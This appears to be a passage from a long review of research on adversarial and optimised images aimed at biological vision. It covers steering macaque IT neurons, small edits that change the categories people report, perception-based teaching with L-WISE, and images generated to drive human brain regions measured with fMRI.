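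The result casts doubt on the idea that engineers need to copy IT to reach its level of robustness, because adversarially trained networks already reach it by this measure. It does not imply that IT is as fragile as an ordinary network. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022) found that fitting networks to IT recordings made the networks harder to fool. The two findings are compatible if IT neurons are more robust than units in ordinary networks and about as robust as units in adversarially trained ones.

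Conclusions about perception are less secure than conclusions about individual neurons. An attack on one neuron can use all of the allowed image change to alter that neuron's response, whereas recognising an object depends on hundreds of neurons together. An animal could therefore see the dog correctly while a few of its neurons responded as if to a gauge. The monkeys also saw each picture for only about a tenth of a second, which left little time for feedback. In a published comment, other researchers called the main experiment illuminating but questioned how Guo and colleagues had interpreted and worded the results.

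If individual IT neurons are this sensitive, people's apparent immunity to adversarial images could come from later processing. People may also be less immune than they seem, because they were tested with images computed for the wrong kind of network. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Gaziv, 2023) supports the second explanation. In that study, small image changes computed using robustly trained networks strongly altered the categories people reported.

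### Why the choice of network matters

A model made from an ordinary network inherits that network's weaknesses. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) showed this in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, using encoding models of three human brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies and places respectively. They fitted the models to fMRI responses from four people, then attacked them using much the same measure of sensitivity as Guo and colleagues.

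The models predicted held-out responses about equally well, but they differed greatly in how easily a small edit changed their predictions. For one ordinary model of the face area, an edit too faint for people to notice pushed the predicted response far outside its expected range. The same edit with its pixels shuffled had little effect. Predictions from models built on robustly trained networks changed much less.

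Edits computed for one ordinary model also tended not to work on others. If several models predict the same brain area equally well but disagree about which small edit matters, most of them must be wrong about the brain. Edits from the robustly trained models transferred better and changed the picture in ways that made sense to a person. McNeal and Ratan Murty did not show these images to anyone in a scanner, so their results concern only models. Prince (2025) tested images in monkey IT and found that those made with a robustly trained model controlled neurons better than those made with an ordinary model of similar accuracy on natural images.

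### Steering a group of neurons in a chosen direction

In 2025, a team including DiCarlo published the most exact attempt so far to steer IT with small image edits. They aimed at response patterns they had chosen freely, such as more activity at three particular sites and no change at the others, whereas Yuan and colleagues had aimed at the response pattern of a real category.

They worked with three macaques, each with two or three grids of 96 electrodes in IT. Most sites responded too variably to be useful, so each experiment used about ten reliable ones. The procedure took two days:

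1. On the first day, the monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs twice each, and 1,000 more that the researchers set aside for testing the model. At a fifth of a second per picture, this required more than an hour of viewing.
2. The researchers fitted a robustly trained network to the responses. Averaged over the sites in an experiment, its noise-corrected accuracy on the test photographs was between 0.65 and 0.79.
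3. They fixed the model, chose target patterns and computed an edit for each combination of photograph and target.
4. On the second day, the monkey saw the original and edited photographs in random order, typically 40 times each. The researchers compared the average firing 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.

The activity of ten sites can be represented as a point in a ten-dimensional space, with one dimension per site, and editing the image moves that point. The experimenters first rescaled the space so that one unit equals the standard deviation of the responses to about 50 natural photographs, which kept sites with high firing rates from dominating the results. They also removed the correlations between sites, so that a move in one direction did not count as a move in another.

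The target is a direction $u$ in this space, written as a list of numbers with a length of 1. If $r(x)$ is the list of rescaled responses to photograph $x$, the edit $\delta$ changes it by

$$\Delta = r(x+\delta) - r(x)$$

The intended effect $m$ is the part of this change that lies along the target direction:

$$m = \Delta \cdot u$$

Everything else is a side effect. Its size $s$ is the length of the remaining change, divided by the square root of the number of remaining dimensions so that it is comparable with $m$:

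$$s = \frac{\lVert \Delta - m\,u \rVert}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of sites. Suppose that there are five sites, and the aim is to raise the first two equally without changing the rest. The target direction is then about 0.71 for each of the first two sites and 0 for the others. An edit that changes the five responses by 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 standard units has an intended effect of

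$$m = 0.71 \times (2.5 + 1.5) \approx 2.8$$

A perfect change of this size would have raised each of the first two sites by 2 units. Every site is therefore off by half a unit, including the two targets, and the side effect is

$$s = \frac{\sqrt{5 \times 0.5^2}}{\sqrt{4}} \approx 0.56$$

The intended effect is about five times as large as the side effect.

To find the edit, the researchers minimised a score computed from the model's predictions of $m$ and $s$:

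$$\min_\delta \; \Big(1 - \frac{m}{1000}\Big)^2 + 10^6 \, \max(0,\, s - b)$$

The first term rewards a larger intended effect. Its target is a shift of 1,000 units in activity, which no edit could reach, so a larger effect always improves the score. The second term is zero while the side effect stays below a limit $b$ and very large above it. The researchers set $b$ between 0.1 and 0.5 standard units. A looser limit allowed a larger intended effect, and with a limit of zero the search found no edit that worked.

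### How far the activity moved

The edits shifted activity along the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard units. About 95% of responses to natural photographs fall within a span of 4 units, so the shift was roughly two thirds of the normal range. If the responses followed a bell curve and the original photograph evoked an average one, only about one natural photograph in 290 would produce a response as high as the edited image did.

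Some experiments targeted a single site, and the change was strong there and much weaker at the others. This resembles the one-hot control of V4 by Bashivan and colleagues, but the pictures remained recognisable photographs. Other experiments targeted up to five of ten sites at once, which allows 637 combinations.

The average of 2.7 is probably higher than it would be for targets picked at random. In three of the four experiments with combined targets, the researchers ranked the 637 combinations by how far the model predicted it could move the activity, then tested the eight highest and the two lowest. In the fourth, they drew the ten targets evenly from the whole ranking.

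For individual photographs, the intended effect was 2.6 times as large as the side effect. Averaging the responses to five to ten photographs edited for the same target raised the ratio to 4.9, because the side effects pointed in different directions for different photographs and partly cancelled, while the intended effects added up. A brain area that combines IT's signals over one or two seconds might therefore receive the intended change with proportionally smaller side effects than any single picture produces, but nobody has yet recorded from such an area to check.

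The researchers described the edits as nearly imperceptible, but they did not test whether monkeys or people could detect them. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same experience, so an edit could greatly change the neurons' activity without altering what the animal sees.

### A test that imitated eye movements

In normal life, the eyes jump several times a second, and each jump puts a different part of the scene in the neurons' receptive fields. An edit that works for one view therefore has to be replaced with one that works for the next.

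To imitate eyes moving around a scene, the researchers took large photographs with a phone and cut eight views from each. They showed the views in a fixed order for 180 milliseconds each, with gaps of only 20 milliseconds, while the monkey kept looking at a dot.

The researchers drew the logo of their university, MIT, as a grid with 11 columns and used each column as a target pattern for six sites. For each column, they edited all eight views and measured the average response. The logo was clearly recognisable when they placed the 11 results side by side. The six sites produced the columns in separate showings, so the whole logo was never present in the monkey's brain at once.

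The average shift was 2.9 standard units in this faster test, compared with 3.2 in a matched test with the usual laboratory timing, and the difference was not significant. Free eye movements would pose a further problem, because the computer would need the next view early enough to calculate its edit, and the search typically took 5,000 steps for each image.

### Limits on the control of neurons

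For someone trying to influence a viewer, one fixed edit for every picture, like a tinted lens, would be much easier to apply than a different edit for each. The researchers tested this idea in the model by penalising differences between the edits for different photographs. As the edits became more alike, the predicted effect fell sharply and finally disappeared. The researchers also applied seven standard Photoshop effects, which adapt to each picture but are not designed to produce a particular neural response. The model predicted that these would generally have much weaker intended effects and larger side effects. The researchers did not check either prediction in a monkey, but both suggest that precise control requires a new calculation for every image.

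The real neurons also followed the targets less cleanly than the model predicted. Possible reasons include peculiarities of each animal's visual system that no shared network captures, flaws in the network as a model of IT, and errors in the fitted readout that matched the network's units to the recorded sites. The third possibility was explored with a simulated monkey built from units of the network itself, which made the network a perfect model of it. Even with more than a million photographs for fitting, the ratio of intended effects to side effects was five times lower than predicted. Fitting errors alone can therefore cause a large shortfall, although the simulation can't show how much they contributed in the real animals.

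Better models would not remove side effects entirely, because activity at some sites tends to rise and fall together whatever the picture shows. The best achievable ratio of intended effects to side effects, as estimated with the model, was below 10 to 1 for the recorded sites.

The model predicted smaller effects for image edits meant to lower a site's response than for edits meant to raise it, so the researchers concentrated on raising responses. The likely reason for the difference is that a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, so an average response has less room to fall than to rise.

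These experiments all depended on electrodes in the animal's brain. The researchers knew which sites they were steering, had thousands of responses from each and controlled where the monkey looked. Yuan and colleagues' edits transferred between monkeys, but they targeted a broad category that many face neurons distinguish, whereas an arbitrary pattern across ten particular sites has no obvious counterpart in another brain.

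Ten sites are also a tiny sample of monkey IT, which contains roughly 10 million neurons. The measure of side effects covers only the recorded sites, so activity elsewhere may have changed undetected. The researchers hope that similar edits, perhaps delivered through augmented-reality glasses, could one day help patients by changing the state of areas connected to IT, such as the amygdala, though they call this speculative. Their monkeys only had to look at a dot, so the experiment could not show whether a shift of 2.7 units changes what the animal perceives, feels or does.

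## Small image changes that alter what people report seeing, 2023 to 2025

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed people perturbed photographs for 63 milliseconds and asked what was in them. The perturbations changed fewer than one in ten answers. Two experiments published in 2023 gave viewers more time. One found a slight bias that persisted even when people could look for as long as they liked. The other found edits that changed most people's answers, but only when a robustly trained network guided the search.

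### Which of two pictures looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two edited copies of the same photograph side by side. In one pair, both copies showed an omelette, but one had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had a perturbation towards another class. The viewer had to say which copy looked more like a cat, and both stayed on the screen until the viewer chose. The omelette was the same in both copies, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

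The $l_\infty$ budget was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with 32 in the main 2018 experiment. The researchers attacked six accurate networks at once. Participants used their own computers, so the researchers also rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at random during the search to favour perturbations that work at different distances and angles. Each person made 96 choices, plus 8 with an obvious answer to check attention.

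The experiment had three versions, each with a different comparison picture. The table uses "cat" as the example, but the researchers also tested other classes.

| The two copies | People | Choices that matched the networks, above the 50% expected by chance (95% confidence interval) | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat edited to be more cat-like, and the same cat edited to be less so | 389 | 3 to 5 points | One edit may simply sharpen the cat and the other blur it |
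| Another object edited towards "cat", and the same object with a mirror image of that edit | 396 | 5 to 7 points | The two edits may not be equally noticeable |
| Another object edited towards "cat", and the same object edited towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | The question makes little sense, so people may interpret it differently |

The third version gives the best evidence. People's choices between the same two pictures shifted depending on whether the question in that block of trials was about cats or trucks, which a general preference for the sharper or cleaner picture can't explain. In the second version, the edits towards "cat" distorted the picture more than the mirror images of those edits did, but a further control showed that people weren't choosing based on the amount of distortion.

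The bias grew with the budget but was still detectable at 2 levels. At that budget, people in the third version agreed with the networks on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network not used in the search. Pictures that affected such outside networks more also tended to affect people more, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.29.

A further experiment, with a budget of 16, compared edits from convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, with edits from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People judged the self-attention edit more like the target class 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The self-attention edits followed the outlines in the original photograph more closely, which may be why people responded to them.

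### Why a preference is weaker than a changed percept

A result of 52% doesn't mean that anyone saw a cat. Suppose that a viewer notices something cat-like in 4 pairs out of 100 and guesses on the other 96. The expected number of matching choices is

$$4 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 96 = 52$$

The same figure could also come from a very weak signal that slightly affects every choice. In either case, the viewer may be unaware of the effect. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and that they still saw the original object clearly.

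The design explains how such a small signal could affect people's answers. Both copies contain the same object and people cannot answer "neither", so any remaining difference between the copies can decide the choice. When the researchers instead showed people one edited picture and asked them to classify it, people made few errors, even at 16 levels. Dujmović and colleagues had already found, with other adversarial images, that agreement between people and networks depends heavily on the answers people can choose from.

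The experiment therefore establishes that human vision registers these perturbations, even when the image is not flashed briefly, but not that they change what a person believes the picture shows. To change that belief, the edit would have to outweigh the visual evidence for the original object.

### Edits computed with robustly trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people online for *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (the conference version is titled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*). Participants saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, and then chose from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

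The researchers used four networks with the same design but different training to guide the edits. One had ordinary training, and the other three had robust training with $l_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, the researchers computed one edit that made the network's answer wrong in any way and eight more that each aimed at a particular wrong category. They varied the size of the edits separately from the training budget.

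These are the results for edits with an $l_2$ budget of 30:

| What guided the edit | People no longer named the original category | People named the chosen category (chance is 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Only slightly more often than for unedited pictures | No effect |
| Robust network, training budget 1 | Less often than with training budget 3 | Less often than with training budget 3 |
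| Robust network, training budget 3 | About 90% | About 60% |
| Robust network, training budget 10 | Often, but less than with training budget 3 | About 60% |
| Blending in a photograph of the chosen category | Not tested | No effect |

The 90% figure alone could mean only that the edits made the animal unrecognisable, because someone who could make out nothing and picked one of the nine buttons at random would miss the original category 89% of the time. The 60% figure is stronger evidence, because most people reported the animal that the researchers had picked in advance, and random guessing would match it only 11% of the time.

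Inattention had little effect on these figures. The researchers used simple trials with a circle or triangle to estimate how often each person answered at random, and corrected for it. On average, people answered at random 4.9% of the time, and at that rate the correction raises a score of about 58% to 60%.

The edits also worked on pictures from outside the original collection. Success at reaching the chosen category was 51% for other photographs of the same nine kinds of animal, 55% for arbitrary photographs and 70% for random noise. Edits towards new categories, such as koala, octopus and zebra, also worked, though they were somewhat less successful on average. When a picture was edited towards two categories at once, people often recognised features of both.

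People were still harder to sway than the networks, typically needing an edit about twice as large as the one that had the same effect on a second robust network of the same kind. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that robust networks were near chance at predicting people's choices on images designed to make those networks disagree. The success of these edits therefore does not mean that robust networks and people have the same boundaries between categories.

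### How large is a budget of 30?

Gaziv and colleagues used colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each stored as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Dividing an $l_2$ distance by the square root of 150,528 (about 388) gives the typical change per number. Multiplying the result by 255 converts it to the usual 0 to 255 scale for pixel values.

| $l_2$ distance | Typical change, in levels out of 255 | What it corresponds to |
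|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | The upper end of what studies of attacks on networks typically use |
| 30 | 20 | The point near which random noise starts to impair people |
| 130 | 85 | Two different natural photographs |
| 388 | 255 | An all-black and an all-white image |

Gaziv and colleagues added random noise of increasing size to photographs to find the threshold at which it caused errors. People misclassified 11.6% of the clean pictures and 13.4% of those with noise up to a size of 30, a difference within the margin of error. Edits of the same size from the robust network made them wrong about 90% of the time. The effect evidently depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size.

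On the same scale, the budgets of 2 to 16 levels that Veerabadran and colleagues used allow edits of roughly 3 to 24 at most, and the 32 levels used in 2018 allow at most 49. The strongest edits that Yuan and colleagues made to human faces measure about 15. An edit of 30 is therefore large for an attack on a network, but smaller than the perturbations that had only a modest effect on people in 2018. The choice of network probably accounts for much of the difference in effect. The comparison among the four networks supports this, because the task, the photographs and the size of the edits were the same for each.

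### Longer viewing made little difference

In the 2018 experiment, the effect seemed to fade when people had longer to look. Gaziv and colleagues checked for this with edits of size 20, shown for 17 to 800 milliseconds. The share of people who no longer named the original category was about the same from 100 to 800 milliseconds, and the same or slightly higher at 17 milliseconds.

In 800 milliseconds, the eyes can move and signals can travel backwards through the visual cortex. If this feedback normally corrects a first impression, it did not do so here. That counts against the idea that people resist adversarial images whenever they have time to think, and supports the other explanation from 2018, that researchers had been using the wrong networks. But the test stopped at 800 milliseconds, so people might still change their minds after studying the picture for ten seconds.

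### An illusion, or a different picture?

An edit that paints frog-like eyes and skin onto a dog may produce a picture of something frog-like. If so, a viewer who calls it a frog is describing what the picture shows. Saying that these edits fool people implies that the picture still shows a dog and the viewer is mistaken.

Elsayed and colleagues defined an adversarial image as one designed to cause a mistake, which requires a correct answer to compare with. They used the answer people give when they have plenty of time, but this standard fails if the altered image also changes the answers of unhurried viewers. They foresaw this problem and warned that anyone who wanted to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than people's own labels.

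There is a strong case that these edits really change the picture. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a highly robust network by altering 10,000 small test photographs, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels. The network misclassified 2,629 of the altered images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify those images. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower than on the same photographs before the attack.

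The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer matched their labels. They kept an image as valid if at least two of the four judges named it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In about 280 of the 727 images (39%), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, and the researchers saw clear depictions of the wrong object. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise. The researchers concluded that it is unfair to count responses to such images as errors, whether by a network or a person. The examples are hard to dismiss, although three judges from the team itself are a weak basis for exact percentages, and blurry thumbnails are easier to alter than large photographs.

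Perturbations can also contain recognisable features. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), people who saw only the perturbation identified the class of the original photograph much more often than chance.

Simple arithmetic points the same way. Squared differences add up across a picture, so replacing a share $a$ of a photograph with the matching part of another costs about $130\sqrt{a}$. A budget of 30 is therefore enough to replace

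$$a = \left(\frac{30}{130}\right)^2 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5% of the picture. In an image 224 pixels wide, that is a square roughly 50 pixels across, which has room for a small animal's face. The edits from the robust network were not pasted squares, but a budget of 30 clearly allows visible features. The trials that began with random noise make the point most plainly. There was no animal in the noise to mistake for another, so people who reported the chosen animal were recognising something that the edit had drawn.

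One can also argue that people are fooled. Most of the information in the original photograph survives an edit of this size, and random noise of the same size leaves people almost as accurate as before. Even blending in a real photograph of the target animal has no effect within the same size limit, which allows a blend of roughly 23% strength. The robust network found the few changes that human vision weights far more heavily than their size would suggest. On this reading, people ignore strong evidence for a dog because of weaker evidence for a frog, much as they do in ordinary visual illusions. Gaziv and colleagues lean towards this view and describe the edits as "wormholes" that lead from one category to a very different one nearby.

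The two readings differ partly in what "small" means. The edits are small when measured in pixels, compared with the difference between two photographs, but may be large when measured by what a person notices, just as a few pencil strokes can turn a drawn smile into a frown. For edits near 30, what a person notices seems the more relevant measure, because people still give the new answer when they look for longer. For the perturbations of 2 levels in the other experiment, neither "fooled" nor "altered picture" fits well, since people still saw the original object.

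The responses don't fully show what viewers saw, because they had only nine buttons to choose from. Someone who saw a dog with frog-like skin had to press either "dog" or "frog". If researchers let people describe the pictures in their own words, with unlimited time and the original alongside, they could learn how often viewers see a convincing frog, a strange hybrid or a dog that someone has tampered with. The difference matters in practice because a convincing frog could mislead someone who never sees the original, whereas viewers could tell that an obvious hybrid had been altered.

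### Using the same edits to teach

The same search can also make a picture easier to recognise, if it raises the network's score for the correct category. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, tried this with a robustly trained network. Their team included Gaziv and DiCarlo, and they presented the work at a conference in 2025. They searched for the edit

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \; L_{\text{true}}(x+\delta) - \frac{\alpha}{K-1} \sum_{c \ne \text{true}} L_c(x+\delta)$$

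where $L_c$ is the network's raw score for category $c$ and $K$ is the number of categories. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 only strengthens the correct category, while setting it to 1 also weakens the competing ones.

In a first test, 62 people saw photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds each and chose from 16 names. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on versions edited within a budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving lighting and contrast made no significant difference to accuracy, although they changed the pictures more than the edits did. The network's score for the correct category predicted fairly well which unedited pictures people would get wrong.

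Talbot and colleagues then combined the two abilities in a training course. Beginners learned to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous colon tissue. They saw 128 pictures and learned the right answer after each. The first block of 16 used only pictures from the easiest 10%, edited with a budget of 8. The pictures got harder and the edits weaker from block to block, until the last two blocks were ordinary. The beginners then took a test on 40 new, unedited pictures.

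The L-WISE groups were more accurate than people who trained on random, unedited pictures. Their accuracy was 60% compared with 47% for moths, and 47% compared with 38% for skin lesions, where guessing would give 25% in both tasks. Their margin above chance was 58% larger for moths, 72% larger for skin lesions and 33% larger for colon tissue. Training on the same number of pictures also took them 20% to 23% less time, because they answered faster.

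The researchers tested parts of the method separately on two of the tasks:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on moths | Accuracy on skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unedited | 47% | 38% |
| Edited, strongest edits first | 58% | 45% |
| Edited, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Edited and selected (L-WISE) | 60% | 47% |

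The edits alone helped, mainly when the strongest came first. Selecting easier pictures helped about as much. Showing the easiest first brought no benefit, since a shuffled order did about as well on skin lesions and significantly better on moths. The full method scored highest, but its lead over the best single component was not statistically significant, and most groups had only about 30 people.

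These results bear on the dispute over illusions because people who trained on the edited images did better on unedited ones. The edits must therefore have strengthened features that really distinguish the categories, since training on images that only exploited a glitch in human vision would not have helped people identify ordinary moths. The edits enlarged the spots on one moth's wings and seemed to exaggerate the irregular border of a melanoma.

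The same exaggeration can mislead learners. Strong edits made harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how much real moles vary. The skin images came mostly from people with pale skin, so edits towards "melanoma" might teach students only how it looks on pale skin. Talbot and colleagues say both problems need investigation before anyone uses the method to train doctors. The test also came straight after training, so it can't show whether the improvement lasts.

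### Images that divide two viewers

The experiments so far treated viewers as interchangeable. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether an image could make one particular person see one thing and another person see something else. They used handwritten digits because people who would agree on almost any real digit can disagree about a shape halfway between a 3 and a 5.

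They generated about 20,000 such digits with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step. At each step they nudged the picture so that one network would classify it as, say, a 3 and another as a 7. The diffusion model served as a prior that kept the results looking like handwriting. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people. Fitting a network to everyone's answers improved its predictions by about 20%, and fitting it further to one person's answers added about 5%.

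The researchers then brought 18 people into the laboratory and paired each with two others. Everyone first classified about 500 digits. The researchers fitted a network to each person and used the two networks in a pair to design about 180 new digits, each intended to make one person give one answer and the partner another. Partners split between the two intended answers, with one person choosing each, about 3 percentage points more often than on the first set. When they split, the share of cases in which each person gave the answer intended for them rose by about 12%.

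Both gains were statistically significant, but the first is small, and the images showed ambiguous digits from the start. Still, the result suggests that a few hundred answers are enough to learn something about how one person differs from another and use it to design an image for that person. Wei and colleagues obtained similar results when they fitted networks to people's answers about natural photographs, but they tested designs for pairs of people only with digits.

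## Images designed for regions of the human brain, 2021 to 2026

Wei and colleagues designed images for particular people using only those people's answers. From 2021, other researchers designed images to raise activity in chosen regions of the human brain, much as earlier experimenters had done for neurons in monkeys and mice.

Researchers designing images for regions of the human brain had to work with the coarse signal of fMRI, so they usually targeted the mean response of all the voxels in a region. Scanning is also slow. Most of this work relies on the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose participants saw one photograph every four seconds. At that pace, the 10,000 presentations of a long XDream search would take 11 hours in the scanner for a single target.

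Researchers usually search for images using an encoding model's predictions rather than responses from a live brain. *MindPilot* (2026) describes a closed loop in which EEG responses guide the search, and one of its tests used a pool of 600 images. EEG follows brain activity much faster than fMRI but locates it less precisely.

Over 30 to 40 sessions, each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, most of them two or three times. They also saw separate sets of faces, bodies, places and words, which researchers used to locate the regions that respond most to each. These include the fusiform face area (FFA), the extrastriate body area (EBA), the parahippocampal place area (PPA) and the visual word form area. Researchers already knew what each of these regions responds to most before anyone designed images for them.

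### From object categories to diffusion models

In 2021, a team including Ratan Murty and Bashivan synthesised images for the FFA, EBA and PPA, and the images matched the categories these regions were known to prefer. In *NeuroGen* (2022), Gu, Jamison and colleagues extended the approach to 24 visual regions in each of eight people. They used BigGAN, a generator that Wang and Ponce later tested in monkeys. BigGAN takes a category label $c$, such as a breed of dog, and a random code $z$.

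The search had two stages. Gu and colleagues first generated 100 pictures in each of 1,000 categories and kept the ten categories with the highest average predicted response. Within each of these, they started from ten random codes and adjusted each code to maximise

$$f(G(c,z)) - \lambda \lVert z \rVert$$

where $f$ is the predicted response, $G$ is the generator and the second term discourages extreme codes. This produced 100 images for each target. Every image had to belong to one of the 1,000 categories, most of which are single objects or animals. When the target was a face region, the pictures often showed animals' faces.

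Luo, Wehbe and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration*, removed this restriction with a method called BrainDiVE. It uses a diffusion model, which repeatedly estimates the noise left in the picture and removes part of it. Normally a text prompt guides the process. BrainDiVE leaves the prompt empty and changes the noise estimate $\hat{n}_t$ at each step:

$$\hat{n}_t' = \hat{n}_t - \gamma \, \sigma_t \, \nabla f(x_t)$$

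Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture, $\sigma_t$ reflects how much noise it still contains, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. The diffusion model then keeps or adds whatever raises the predicted response. Early in the process the picture is mostly noise, and an encoding model can't make useful predictions from noise, so the method applies $f$ mainly to an estimate of the finished picture.

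Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each target and kept the 100 with the highest predictions. A separate network sorted these into five categories. The table shows the share of images that matched the region's known preference in one participant. Results for a second participant were similar.

| Region's known preference | All photographs | 100 photographs with the highest measured response | 100 best BrainDiVE images |
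|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 17% | 40% | 61% |
| Places | 30% | 68% | 97% |
| Bodies | 32% | 49% | 75% |
| Words | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Food | 11% | 78% | 92% |

The comparison somewhat favours the generated images, because noise in the scans will have put some unsuitable photographs in the top 100. It also measures what the pictures show, not how strongly a brain responds to them.

BrainDiVE could also bring out differences within a single brain region. Luo and colleagues divided a scene region into two clusters of voxels and asked people to compare the images generated for each. The raters found mostly indoor scenes for one cluster and distant outdoor views for the other. The photographs that had activated the two clusters in the scanner showed the same contrast, often less strongly, so the generator was probably exaggerating a real difference. Luo and colleagues did not scan anyone looking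 at the generated images but named this as the next step.

### NeuroVolve step by step

BrainDiVE has to calculate gradients through the image generator at every step. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, avoid this cost by searching an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what a picture shows, and drawing the picture afterwards. For one person and one region, the pipeline works as follows:

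1. The researchers choose a starting photograph, for example of a cat. A pretrained vision-language model turns it into 16 lists of 768 numbers each, or 12,288 numbers in all.
2. An encoding model fitted to that person's scans predicts the response of each voxel from these numbers.
3. The researchers define a score, such as the average predicted response of the FFA.
4. An algorithm adjusts the 12,288 numbers over 300 steps to raise the score. It changes none of the networks.
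5. A diffusion model draws a picture from the adjusted numbers, with an empty text prompt.
6. A second encoding model, built on a different network, predicts the response to the finished picture. The researchers rank the pictures by this prediction.

The last step guards against two problems. The search in step 4 raises a score for the embedding, but the drawn picture might not keep the gain. The search may also exploit errors in the first encoding model. The second model is less likely to have those errors, but it may share some because both models learned from the same person's scans.

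The score can also combine regions. To activate regions $i$ and $j$ together, Chen and colleagues maximised

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m_i + m_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\lvert m_i - m_j \rvert = \min(m_i, m_j)$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the average predicted responses. The expression equals the smaller of the two, so the search can't succeed by driving one region and neglecting the other. Responses of 1.0 and 0.2 score 0.2, while two responses of 0.5 score 0.5. Images for the FFA and PPA together showed faces with buildings or rooms around them. When the aim was to raise the FFA and lower the PPA, the faces appeared on plain backgrounds. Chen and colleagues checked these combinations only with the second encoding model.

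### Videos evolved from prompts

Some visual regions respond mainly to movement, which a still image can't supply. In *NEvo*, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) searched for two-second videos by evolving the text prompts given to a video generator. Each prompt is a list of choices, such as the subject, lighting, camera movement and how people interact.

The search uses a genetic algorithm, as XDream does, but scores each picture or video by the target region's predicted response. It keeps 20 prompts at a time, breeds new ones from the best 30% and gives each choice a 20% chance of changing at random. To save time, the search first evaluates 400 still images, then uses the best one as the first frame and evaluates 200 ways of animating it.

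The predicted responses to the optimised videos matched or exceeded strong responses to real clips and to the videos normally used to locate these regions. Movement accounted for part of the effect. The predicted response to an optimised video was higher than to its first frame held still, by 0.61 units in MT, a motion region, and by 0.14 in the FFA. An adaptation of BrainDiVE's gradient method to video failed. Its videos produced predicted responses that averaged only 24% of those to ordinary clips.

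In another test, every video began with the same two stacked discs of plasticine. In videos optimised for a region involved in social perception, the discs developed face-like features and moved in a coordinated way, whereas in those optimised for MT they mostly slid and oscillated. All of these results are predictions, and Tang and colleagues write that human scans are necessary because the videos may partly reflect biases in the model.

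### What happened in the scanner

Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) ran the first measured test of images designed this way for human brain regions, in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*. They averaged encoding models of the eight people in the dataset, used NeuroGen to design images for that average, and showed the images to six new people.

The three target regions were the EBA, the first of two parts of the FFA, and the first part of the visual word form area. For each region, the six people saw 40 synthetic images with the highest predicted responses and 40 with average ones. They also saw two matching sets of photographs, selected from 72,000 using the same model. Each image appeared for two seconds. Gu and colleagues measured responses in 14 regions, made up of the three targets and others with similar preferences.

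In all three targets, the "highest" images produced significantly more activity than the "average" ones. The difference was larger where the model predicted a person's responses more accurately. The comparison with the best photographs was much less favourable:

| Region | Was it a target? | Images with the stronger measured response |
|---|---|---|
| First fusiform face area | Yes | No significant difference |
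| Extrastriate body area | Yes | No significant difference |
| First visual word form area | Yes | Photographs |
| Anterior temporal face area | No | Synthetic images |
| First fusiform body area | No | Synthetic images |
| Medial temporal face area | No | Photographs |
| Second visual word form area | No | Photographs |

The synthetic images therefore did not beat the best photographs in any region they were designed for. They did better in two other regions, and the advantage in the anterior temporal face area appeared again in a second session. The synthetic images did not beat the photographs for words because the writing BigGAN generated on objects such as bottles and speedometers was illegible, whereas the best photographs included readable road signs.

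This is weaker than the control that Bashivan and colleagues achieved in monkey V4. Gu and colleagues cite the limits of fMRI and the lack of live feedback during the search as reasons. They had also set the generator to favour realistic pictures over varied ones, which kept the images close to photographs. The photographs used for comparison came from a pool of 72,000, which also made them harder for the generated images to outperform.

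Shinkle and Lescroart adjusted pixels directly, without an image generator, using a method they call voxel-weighted activation maximisation. They scanned four people and targeted V3, the lateral occipital cortex, the FFA, the EBA and the retrosplenial complex, which responds to scenes. Before each search, they subtracted the average feature weights of the five regions from those of the target, so the image would emphasise what set that region apart.

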